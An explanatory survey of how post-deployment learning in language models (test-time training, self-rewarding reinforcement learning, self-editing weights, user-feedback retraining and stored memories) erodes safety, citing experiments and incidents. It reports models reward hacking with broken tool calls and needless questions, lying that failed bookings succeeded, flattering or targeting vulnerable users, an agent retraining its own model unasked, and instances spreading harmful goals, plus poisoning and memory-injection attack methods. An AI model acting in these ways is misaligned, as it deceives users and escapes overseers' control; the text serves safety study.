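Sample filtering refuses to learn from images with uncertain predictions. Su and colleagues added this and two other safeguards, one after another, to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C. They tested the results against one attack that makes the model very unsure and another that makes it confidently wrong. The numbers are error rates in per cent, and the rate without an attack or any safeguards was 19.7:

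| Safeguards | Attack with uncertain images | Attack with confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 54.1 |
| Filtering | 35.9 | 46.2 |
| Filtering and altered copies of each image | 20.1 | 24.0 |
| Both of these and a moving average of the weights | 19.8 | 20.2 |

Filtering alone did little against confident errors, and it also failed against Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, whose images produced even more confident predictions than ordinary images did. The altered copies helped more because the model had to give consistent answers across versions of an image, and a pattern designed for one version may not work on another. This kind of robustness need not reduce accuracy. Without an attack, CoTTA, which uses both altered copies and a moving average, made fewer errors than TENT on CIFAR-10-C and about as many on ImageNet-C.

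An attacker can adapt to these safeguards too. CoTTA reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13 per cent, but the rate rose to about 41 per cent when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images.

A service can prevent one customer's images from affecting another's predictions by adapting to one image at a time and discarding each update. Wu and colleagues note that such methods usually perform worse than those that use a whole batch. A compromise is to keep a separate adapted copy of the classifier for each customer, but the copy for a customer who sends only ten images then relies on statistics from those ten.

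## Language models that change their weights while answering

Language models can also use test-time training (TTT), which updates the model's weights with a few gradient steps on the prompt or on related examples before each answer. The weights are usually reset afterwards. TTT can improve a model's work on long texts and abstract puzzles, as Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski explain in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026).

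When the model trains on the prompt itself, it uses the same loss as in its original training:

loss = −Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

Here x_i is the i-th token (a word or part of a word), and p is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens. A token with a predicted probability of 10 per cent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with 20 per cent adds 1.6. Each step changes the weights to make the prompt slightly more predictable. If a question is full of a company's own abbreviations, this may help the model handle them.

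### Safety after a few steps on the prompt

The loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so an update that makes the prompt more predictable can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

Antonelli and colleagues tested this with 50 harmful requests on seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model trained on the plain wording of a request, with no disguise and no harmful examples, and then answered it ten times. Another language model judged the answers. With LoRA, a technique that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer in ten tries rose from 4 to 17 per cent on average.

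Most individual answers were still safe, but a user can usually ask again. If every request had the same chance of an unsafe answer, 17 per cent in ten tries would mean just under 2 per cent per try.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the highest rates that Antonelli and colleagues report for each one, some with LoRA and some with steps that changed all the weights:

| Model | Unsafe without adaptation (%) | Highest after adaptation (%) |
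|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 |

(The number before the B is the model's size in billions of weights.)

More training did not always lead to more unsafe answers. Qwen3 8B gave unsafe answers to 16 per cent of the requests after one training step, 4 per cent after two and 2 per cent after five. One possible reason is that a model trained too long on a single prompt starts to repeat it or produce gibberish, which the researchers counted as safe. They added a separate check for such output because the usual judge classed all 50 examples of it as unsafe. Without the check, the unsafe-answer rates would have been up to 13 percentage points too high.

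The two largest models were hardly affected, but the researchers used training settings borrowed from smaller models, and settings chosen for the large ones might have had more effect. They also ran the test through a commercial fine-tuning service, where five or ten steps on the plain prompt produced no unsafe answers from Qwen3 8B or from a model with 120 billion weights. Deliberate attacks succeeded far more often, averaging above 90 per cent in the local tests, and they also worked on the large models.

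### What a reset protects

Resetting the weights to θ(0) after each question prevents these changes from accumulating, so one user's prompt can't change another user's answers, and an attacker can't move the model a little further each day.

Resetting the weights does not undo an answer the changed model has already given. A person asking for dangerous instructions wants the safeguards to fail, and a single answer may be enough to harm others. If the model is an agent, the reset also does not recall emails it sent, restore files it deleted, or erase anything it wrote to a stored memory.

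A reset also doesn't make the original safety test valid. The testers examined θ(0), but each user gets an answer from an adapted model that exists for only a few seconds. To test the system people use, an evaluator would have to run the adaptation on every test prompt.

### Rewarding agreement

Some methods keep their updates from one question to the next. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025), trains a model on a set of questions without using the correct answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. The method then picks 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. An update makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Training goes through the set many times, such as 80 times for the AIME 2024 mathematics contest.

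The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on that contest but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions.

A model can improve by training on its own most common answers if correct answers coincide more often than wrong ones do. If 15 of the 64 solutions end in 204 and no other answer appears more than six times, 204 becomes the label even though the other 49 solutions end differently. Training then makes the model more likely to answer 204, and what it learns may help it with the next problem. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models became more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so the models did more than copy the first set of labels.

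The same procedure makes things worse when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model picks the right one 40 per cent of the time. One sample then gives the right label 40 per cent of the time, five samples give it 32 per cent of the time, and 64 samples only 4 per cent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If the model gives the right answer with probability ρ, the chance that the vote of m samples differs from the model's true majority is at most

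exp(−2m(ρ − 1/2)²)

When ρ is 0.4 or 0.6, this is 28 per cent for 64 samples and 0.6 per cent for 256. More votes therefore make the label more stable, but they can't correct a wrong majority.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round, and uses an outside tool to correct the error. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) instead rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, since a weak consensus can amplify noise. This doesn't help if the model is consistently wrong because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a clear majority for a wrong answer looks just as reliable as one for the right answer. Telling them apart generally takes outside information. Feedback loops in ordinary retraining could at least settle on a weak outside signal, but here the model is the only source of labels.

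### How a tendency becomes a rule

A service that trains on its users' prompts will receive some requests it should refuse. Suppose the model refuses one of these with probability 0.6, and all refusals count as one answer and all compliant replies as another. In 64 samples, the expected number of refusals is 38.4, with a standard deviation of √(64 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.9. Refusal becomes the label if it gets at least 33 votes, which happens about 93 per cent of the time. Compliance becomes the label about 4 per cent of the time, and the rest are ties.

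A toy model with one adjustable number, s, illustrates the effect of this training. It refuses with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). When refusal wins the vote, the expected reward is p, and its gradient with respect to s is p(1 − p). With a step size of 1, repeated wins raise p from 0.6 to 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75 over the first three updates, and to 0.89 after ten. Once p is 0.7, refusal wins more than 99.9 per cent of votes, so updates almost never lower p. If p had started at 0.4, the same process would have made the model comply nearly every time.

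Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on five real models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. They mixed maths problems from AMC, a school competition, with harmful requests from one of three collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. There were six harmful requests for every ten maths problems. The table shows the percentage of other requests from the same collection that got a harmful answer, before and after 250 training steps:

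| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies whichever behaviour is dominant, safe or harmful. Their evidence is much stronger for safe behaviour. Of the 12 runs that began with mostly safe answers, 11 ended with fewer harmful ones. Among the three runs that began with mostly harmful answers, the harmful share rose clearly in one, stayed about the same in another and fell to zero in the third.

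One of the falls may be unrelated to the harmful requests. When Llama 3B trained on maths alone, its rate on WildJailbreak fell from 35 to 5 per cent, more than it fell when the harmful requests were mixed in. In the other 14 comparisons, training on maths alone changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points.

These results don't contradict the tests by Antonelli and colleagues, in which training on a harmful request made unsafe answers more common. In those tests, the model trained on the wording of the request, while here it trained on its own winning replies, most of which were refusals.

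### Why refusals had an advantage

The voting method compares final answers, which is simple for maths but awkward for ordinary prose. Khattar and colleagues' program treated the last token of each reply as its answer. Refusals tend to end alike, with "sorry" or "cannot comply", so they count as the same answer, while harmful replies end in many ways and their votes are spread across different answers.

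The ending of a refusal can therefore become the label even when the model usually complies. Suppose 70 per cent of the replies are compliant, but none of their endings accounts for more than a tenth of all replies. The other 30 per cent are refusals, and two thirds of them end in "sorry", so that word gets 20 per cent of the votes and becomes the label. This may explain how the share of harmful replies from Qwen 0.5B fell from 74 per cent to zero.

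The direction of the change thus depends partly on how a program reads the end of a sentence. Preliminary runs used a different rule, which gave every reply without a number the same blank label. Refusals often increased even more in these runs, though not for every model and collection. Khattar and colleagues left the explanation for later work. Compliant replies may contain numbers more often, for instance in lists of steps, which would keep them out of the majority that received the blank label.

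### The cost in maths and the effect of harmless requests

The gains in safety came at a price. All 15 runs with harmful requests ended with lower maths accuracy than the same model reached by training on maths alone, even though the mixed runs got 350 steps, instead of 250, to make up for the maths problems they missed. The Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy. In eight of the nine Llama runs, accuracy ended below where it had started:

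| Model | Before training (%) | Maths alone (%) | With harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7–13.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 32.3–36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 1.2–6.1 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1–21.7 |
| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 0.0–9.0 |

In the training logs, the models began to reuse stock phrases in their maths too after being rewarded for identical refusals, which may explain this result. Llama 1B often wrote that a question was "a classic problem" with the answer 0, whatever the correct answer was.

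As a check, Khattar and colleagues added a filter that gave no reward when the winning label wasn't a number, so the model no longer learned from the harmful requests. With ordinary jailbreaks and Qwen 0.5B, this eliminated both the extra refusals and the drop in maths performance, but prompts written to exploit the method got past the filter.

Harmless requests weakened safety more than most of the harmful ones did. When the researchers replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary instructions from a public dataset, the share of harmful answers on JailbreakV-28k rose in all five models. It rose from 27 to 38 per cent in Qwen 0.5B, from 9 to 22 in Llama 1B and from 4 to 20 in Llama 3B, but by only 2 or 3 points in the other two. Rewards for following instructions probably made the models more willing to follow any instruction. Earlier research had found a similar effect in ordinary fine-tuning.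 The result with harmless requests is more worrying for a real service, because most of its traffic is ordinary instructions, which an operator would have no reason to filter out.

The experiments used small models and repeated about 130 prompts many times, whereas a public service would see far more variety. Khattar and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which might have reduced all of these effects, including the improvement in maths. No one has yet tested mixed traffic on the large models that companies deploy.

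### Weights that change by design

In some newer architectures, some of the network's weights change with every token the model reads. Researchers call these fast weights, as opposed to slow weights, which stay fixed after training. *Titans* is one such design. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes it as combining ordinary attention, which serves as short-term memory, with a small neural network that serves as long-term memory. That network updates throughout inference, and the size of each update depends on how surprising the new input is.

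Gated DeltaNet, a related design, has a simple update rule. It keeps a matrix S that links "keys" to "values", both of which are vectors that the model computes from the current token:

S(t) = αS(t−1) + β(v − αS(t−1)k)kᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the value v and what the matrix would have returned for the key k. β is the step size, and α makes old content fade. Replacing the vectors with plain numbers and setting k = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives the navigation app's rule. If α is 0.99, fading alone leaves about 37 per cent of an old entry after 100 tokens.

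Fast weights are already in models that anyone can download. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the Qwen3.5 family, which mixes Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention. In normal use, the fast weights are reset for each conversation, so malicious text affects only the conversation it appears in, as it would in an ordinary context. The slow weights, which hold the safety training, don't change. The risk would be greater if an operator saved the fast weights from one session and loaded them in another, because they would then act as a stored memory that nobody can read.

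There is little evidence about the security of these models. The experiments with harmful requests added gradient steps to models and did not attack fast weights, so their results don't apply to fast weights. A rule that learns more from surprising text might give an attacker more influence per word, but this is an untested guess. Titans has also been hard to test independently because its original publication came without code and left several design choices unclear.

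### Updates that stay

When a system keeps its new weights, small losses of safety can add up. *Self-Adapting Language Models* describes SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training examples and can also choose settings for the update, such as how strongly to train. The input then influences both the training data and how the update is done, so a developer who wants to limit the size of each update has to enforce the limit outside the model.

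In November 2026, Fan and colleagues had a model edit its own weights without training. They gave it the weights, a record of the practice problems it had got wrong, and a Python session that blocked gradients. The model could run itself up to 20 times to look for the cause of its mistakes before it wrote new values into the weights. The best edit raised the accuracy of the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 on 490 new maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Part of the improvement came from the model getting stuck less often; on one problem, the original had repeated the same sentence 549 times.

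Smaller models could damage their own performance. The 9-billion-weight version submitted an edit that had failed its own tests, and its accuracy fell from 47.5 per cent to zero. In the sessions that produced the best results, a program first tested each proposed edit on practice problems hidden from the model, and in five of the first eight sessions the model then left its weights unchanged. Each session also started from the original weights, so edits didn't accumulate. These safeguards protected accuracy, but a test on maths problems can't show whether an edit has made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and Fan and colleagues did not study an attacker who tampers with the practice problems.

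### Agents that retrain their own model

An agent may also decide to retrain a model without being asked. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes an experiment in which the same open-weight model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate plain English into kelp, a query language Irregular had invented, but it got every test query wrong.

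Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training. The agent concluded that the model was at fault, fine-tuned it, and replaced the old version with the new one. The same model also ran the agent, so future copies of the agent would run on the fine-tuned version.

Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and to training tools, and less likely when the application's own code offered an obvious fix. Capable models suggested it even when nothing in the task or the files hinted at it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. The agents were given everything they needed, including permission to deploy, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary companies.

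In further tests, Irregular showed that a retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the source. Retraining also removed a refusal the model had learned earlier. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model.

An outsider could exploit an agent that repairs a model from user complaints or files in a repository. The agent may train on text the outsider wrote, and the updated model then reaches everyone who uses it. How much text the outsider would need to plant, and whether the agent would notice, are open questions. The company might not know about the update if it had allowed the agent to train models and to deploy software, but had never decided that the agent could deploy a model it had trained.

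## Learning from user feedback and stored memories

Companies also retrain models on purpose, using data about how customers respond to them. Suppose CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, fixes a bug by switching off a security check. The programmer keeps the edit because the program now runs, without noticing that the check is off. The editor records an accepted edit, a scoring program turns the record into a reward of 1, and the next round of training makes such fixes more likely for every customer. Every step works as designed, but the reward doesn't measure whether the code is secure, which the programmer also wanted.

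### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding model, Composer, goes through a loop like this as often as every five hours. Coding models mostly practise in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that these environments imitate a computer much better than they imitate a user, so Cursor also trains Composer on real sessions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. If the new checkpoint shows no significant decline on the company's own tests, Cursor releases it.

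Because the cycle is short, the model learns almost entirely from sessions it produced itself. Jackson and colleagues expect training on data from older versions to carry a greater risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh data gives a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor checked the results for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Edits by the retrained version stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often. Users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delays fell by 10.3 per cent.

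Composer also learned reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it was never penalized for those failures.

Jackson and colleagues don't explain how a model can learn this from examples that never reach training, but a simple mechanism would be enough. Suppose Composer fails at three out of four proper attempts at some hard task, and gets 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The average reward is −0.5, so training makes proper attempts less likely. Broken calls get no penalty, so their share grows. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls in training and counting them as failures.

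Composer also began to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the task. Such questions are often useful, but the reward did not penalize asking too many, and Composer would have almost stopped editing if Cursor had not intervened. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

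Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each hack becomes a kind of bug report. This assumes that the reward captures what users want, which it didn't in Cursor's own two cases. Users may well have noticed the broken calls, but the software discarded those examples. Users may have found the questions irritating, but Cursor caught the problem through its monitoring. The argument is weaker still for faults that users can't see. CodeBot's insecure fix, for example, would stay in the customer's code, and Cursor's first measure counts that as a success.

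Cursor expects agents to work for hours between user reactions, with users then judging a finished result instead of a single edit. That judgement is clearer but less frequent, and it gives little information about which step went wrong. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, one error among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward. For this later model, Cursor inserted a written hint at the faulty step, looked at how the hint changed the next-word probabilities, and trained the model towards the changed probabilities for that step only.

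### Learning whom to mislead

A model trained on users' approval may learn to get it dishonestly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models generated these ratings.

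In one test, the user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned an error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of booking instead. In another test, users described a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave good ratings to replies that supported it, so the model learned to encourage the habit.

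Most real people wouldn't reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

The other 98 per cent of users offer no protection. If they give 1 for a responsible answer and −1 for a harmful one, while the remaining 2 per cent do the opposite, a model that treats everyone alike does best by always answering responsibly, with an average reward of 0.96. But it can get 1 if it tells the groups apart and gives each the answers it rewards. Any clue that separates them is therefore worth learning, and adding more users in the same proportions doesn't change that.

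Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, which was harder to detect. Mixing in standard safety examples did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests, even without the safety examples.

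The researchers chose situations in which they expected problems, and they acknowledge that one of their four set-ups was unrealistic. They found similar effects in other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but did not test with real users, whose ratings could be harder or easier to exploit. Paid raters are safer in one respect, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a chatbot with stored memories may know a great deal about the user who rates it.

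### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case in which training on ratings went wrong. On 25 April, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

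The update combined several changes that had each looked good on their own, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. OpenAI's assessment was early and did not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

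Before its release, the new model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. Two days after the rollout, it concluded that this had been a mistake. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

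The episode only partly supports Cursor's argument. User feedback helped expose the problem, but only after release, and the bad version had done better in an A/B test with real users. People can enjoy each flattering answer and still end up worse off if flattery is all they hear. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

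### Ratings from an attacker

Nobody was trying to corrupt GPT-4o, but *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who is trying to corrupt a model and has no special access to it. This attacker can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers, so the model has to produce a false statement before the attacker can reward it.

The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then gives a thumbs-up whenever the false one appears. The coin flip makes the false statement common enough to reward, but not so common that a reward would change little. In trials with GPT-5, the model gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time.

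Hillel and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker. The false statements described an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to each prompt. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

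Diluting the attack with honest ratings helped less than one might expect. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false answer 73 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because they all push the model the same way, while feedback on other subjects pushes in unrelated directions and so does not correct the false claim.

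The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The false facts hardly appeared until the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, and even then only 16 per cent of answers contained them. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a security check in 60 per cent of its programs. The model could presumably already write such code, so training only had to make it more common.

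The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was about 11 per cent in multiple-choice tests and 5 per cent in open answers. This is far smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. A company could easily notice one account that sends hundreds of coin-flip prompts. The experiments used open models and didn't test the filters that commercial services may apply.

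### How a false memory takes effect

Planting a false memory takes much less effort than retraining a model, and ordinary businesses are already trying it. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, including some in health and finance. Free software makes the buttons easy to add. The count covers attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the reported effects in its own Copilot.

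A planted memory has to get through several steps before it does any harm. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write these as

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Here M is the memory store and U is the user's current request with any attached document. The writing program W selects what to add to M, which gives the new store M′. When the user makes another request U′ in a later session, the retrieval program R picks out memories that seem relevant, and the language model G uses them to produce the answer y. W is the update rule, and whoever wrote the attached document supplies part of the data W uses.

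Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls only a document, such as a web page or a file in a code repository, and can't see the user's memories or later conversations. The attacker uses the document to try to make the assistant save something false about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or always want exported files sent to a certain address. To create a reusable attack, the researchers had one language model draft the wording and another explain why failed attempts hadn't worked.

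They tested it on six models current in spring 2026. The table shows how often a document planted a false preference or belief when the assistant managed its own memory. In the defended tests, the assistant was given carefully optimised instructions not to save memories from outside documents. The last column shows the defended tests in which the attacker adapted the attack to those instructions.

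| Model | No defence (%) | Defended (%) | Defended, adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 6.2 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 0.4 | 25.2 |

(The paper's text gives 21.8 for the last of these numbers.)

Memories meant to make an agent take some action were harder to plant. Without a defence, the success rate was 6.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and between 67 and 97 per cent for the others. Part of the difference came from the software around the models. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers ran it in a set-up like Claude's or Gemini's.

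Once stored, a false memory mostly stays inactive until its subject comes up. Retrieval found it for at least 90 per cent of related requests and 3 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. An attacker can make retrieval more likely by wording the memory like the questions the user will probably ask. Agents that received a planted memory during a related task acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. With all the steps combined, related requests led to the attacker's result in 41 to 74 per cent of tests on preferences and beliefs, and in 3 to 66 per cent of tests on actions, depending on the model.

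Pulipaka and colleagues also took some attacks that had worked in these tests and tried them on public websites. They planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. A new attack would probably succeed less often, since these had all worked before.

*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* reported planting false records more than 95 per cent of the time, though *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the conditions were largely idealised. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents did 91 to 97 per cent of their tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 per cent of their responses towards the attacker's goal. Entries that came through tools or other agents did more damage than entries from the user, so a company that checks only what users type will miss the more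 dangerous entries.

### Experience that makes agents less careful

Memories can make an agent less safe even when there is no attacker. Some agents save short lessons from past tasks and read the relevant ones before starting a new task, while the model's weights stay the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that had collected lessons from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. When the agent was asked to write harmful programs with these lessons in its context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

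Shao and colleagues also found that agents copied shortcuts from their records. If past refunds had earned good ratings, a customer service agent might offer one that nobody had requested. In a medical example, the records favoured calming advice, and the agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. Leading models made such mistakes in more than 60 per cent of cases. The researchers had written the records by hand to contain a tempting shortcut, so real ones may be less misleading, but similar behaviour appeared when they simulated whole conversations.

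Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether the lessons themselves cause the problem or whether any longer prompt would have the same effect. Their agents saved experience from harmless web tasks only. As a control, the researchers removed the lessons and lengthened the agent's instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that agents carried out:

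| Model | Before | With experience | With longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase. Records of completed tasks show an agent how to proceed but rarely when to stop. Agents became less safe when they retrieved more of these records at once, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety as experience accumulated. The harmless instructions in the test-time training experiments had a similar effect on refusals, although those experiments changed the models' weights.

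Some of the increase reflects greater skill rather than weaker caution. In some cases the agent learned the correct output format from the records, so it completed a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to do. Zhao and colleagues attribute 5 per cent of GPT-4o's newly unsafe web cases to this, but 39 per cent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's in a simulated household.

An agent in real use also receives harmful requests, and it may save its refusals. When Zhao and colleagues added refusals to the memory, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Saved records of harmful tasks the agent had completed made it even less safe. Someone who gets an agent to carry out one harmful request may therefore make it easier to get the agent to carry out the next.

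### Spread from one instance to another

A company usually runs many copies of the same model. If they share a memory, a bad note written by one can lead others to write similar notes, and how long notes last can decide whether the problem spreads. As an invented example, suppose 50 sessions read a note before somebody deletes it, and one reader in 25 saves something similar. Each note then leads to two more on average, and the number of new notes doubles with each generation. If the company instead deletes notes after 20 readings, each leads to only 0.8 more on average, and the problem dies out.

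Training can also spread a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later found that a reward used to train the optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors with such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

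During training, mentions of goblins also became more common in samples without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI also found many mentions of them in the examples it used to train GPT-5.5, some of which earlier models had probably written. It withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins even more than its predecessor. A reward that applied to a small part of the service had changed a later model for everyone, and a less noticeable habit might have taken longer to trace.

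*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model can pass its tests honestly because it behaves well in nearly all situations. After release, one instance might adopt a harmful long-term goal in some rare situation, such as an unusually ambitious task. That instance would have a reason to spread the goal, because other instances could then help achieve it. It might leave text in shared code, alter memory files or the instructions that other instances receive, or tamper with the servers that run the model. Testers would struggle to detect this risk before release, since the model wouldn't have been hiding anything.

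A commenter on an earlier essay, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, objects that competition among written memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, so if reinforcement learning hasn't made a model power-seeking, written memories are unlikely to. The commenter concedes that this is less reassuring if developers worked hard to prevent power-seeking during training but did nothing afterwards.

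There is little direct evidence. Redwood Research cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The trait apparently spread through public posts, without any long-term plan. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* reports preliminary results, supported by a test from the UK AI Security Institute, in which leading models sometimes continued harmful work that was already under way. This matters because one instance can start something harmful and others can continue it, so spread doesn't require every instance to develop a harmful goal independently.

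Redwood Research considered deliberate spread quite unlikely with the models it discussed, because they were too unreliable and too poor at secrecy and long-term planning. Of the company reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos examined the danger explicitly, and that report's argument for safety relied mainly on the same weaknesses. Redwood Research agreed but expected the weaknesses to disappear soon, after which Anthropic would need a different argument.

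## How an agent that knows the update rule can exploit a learner

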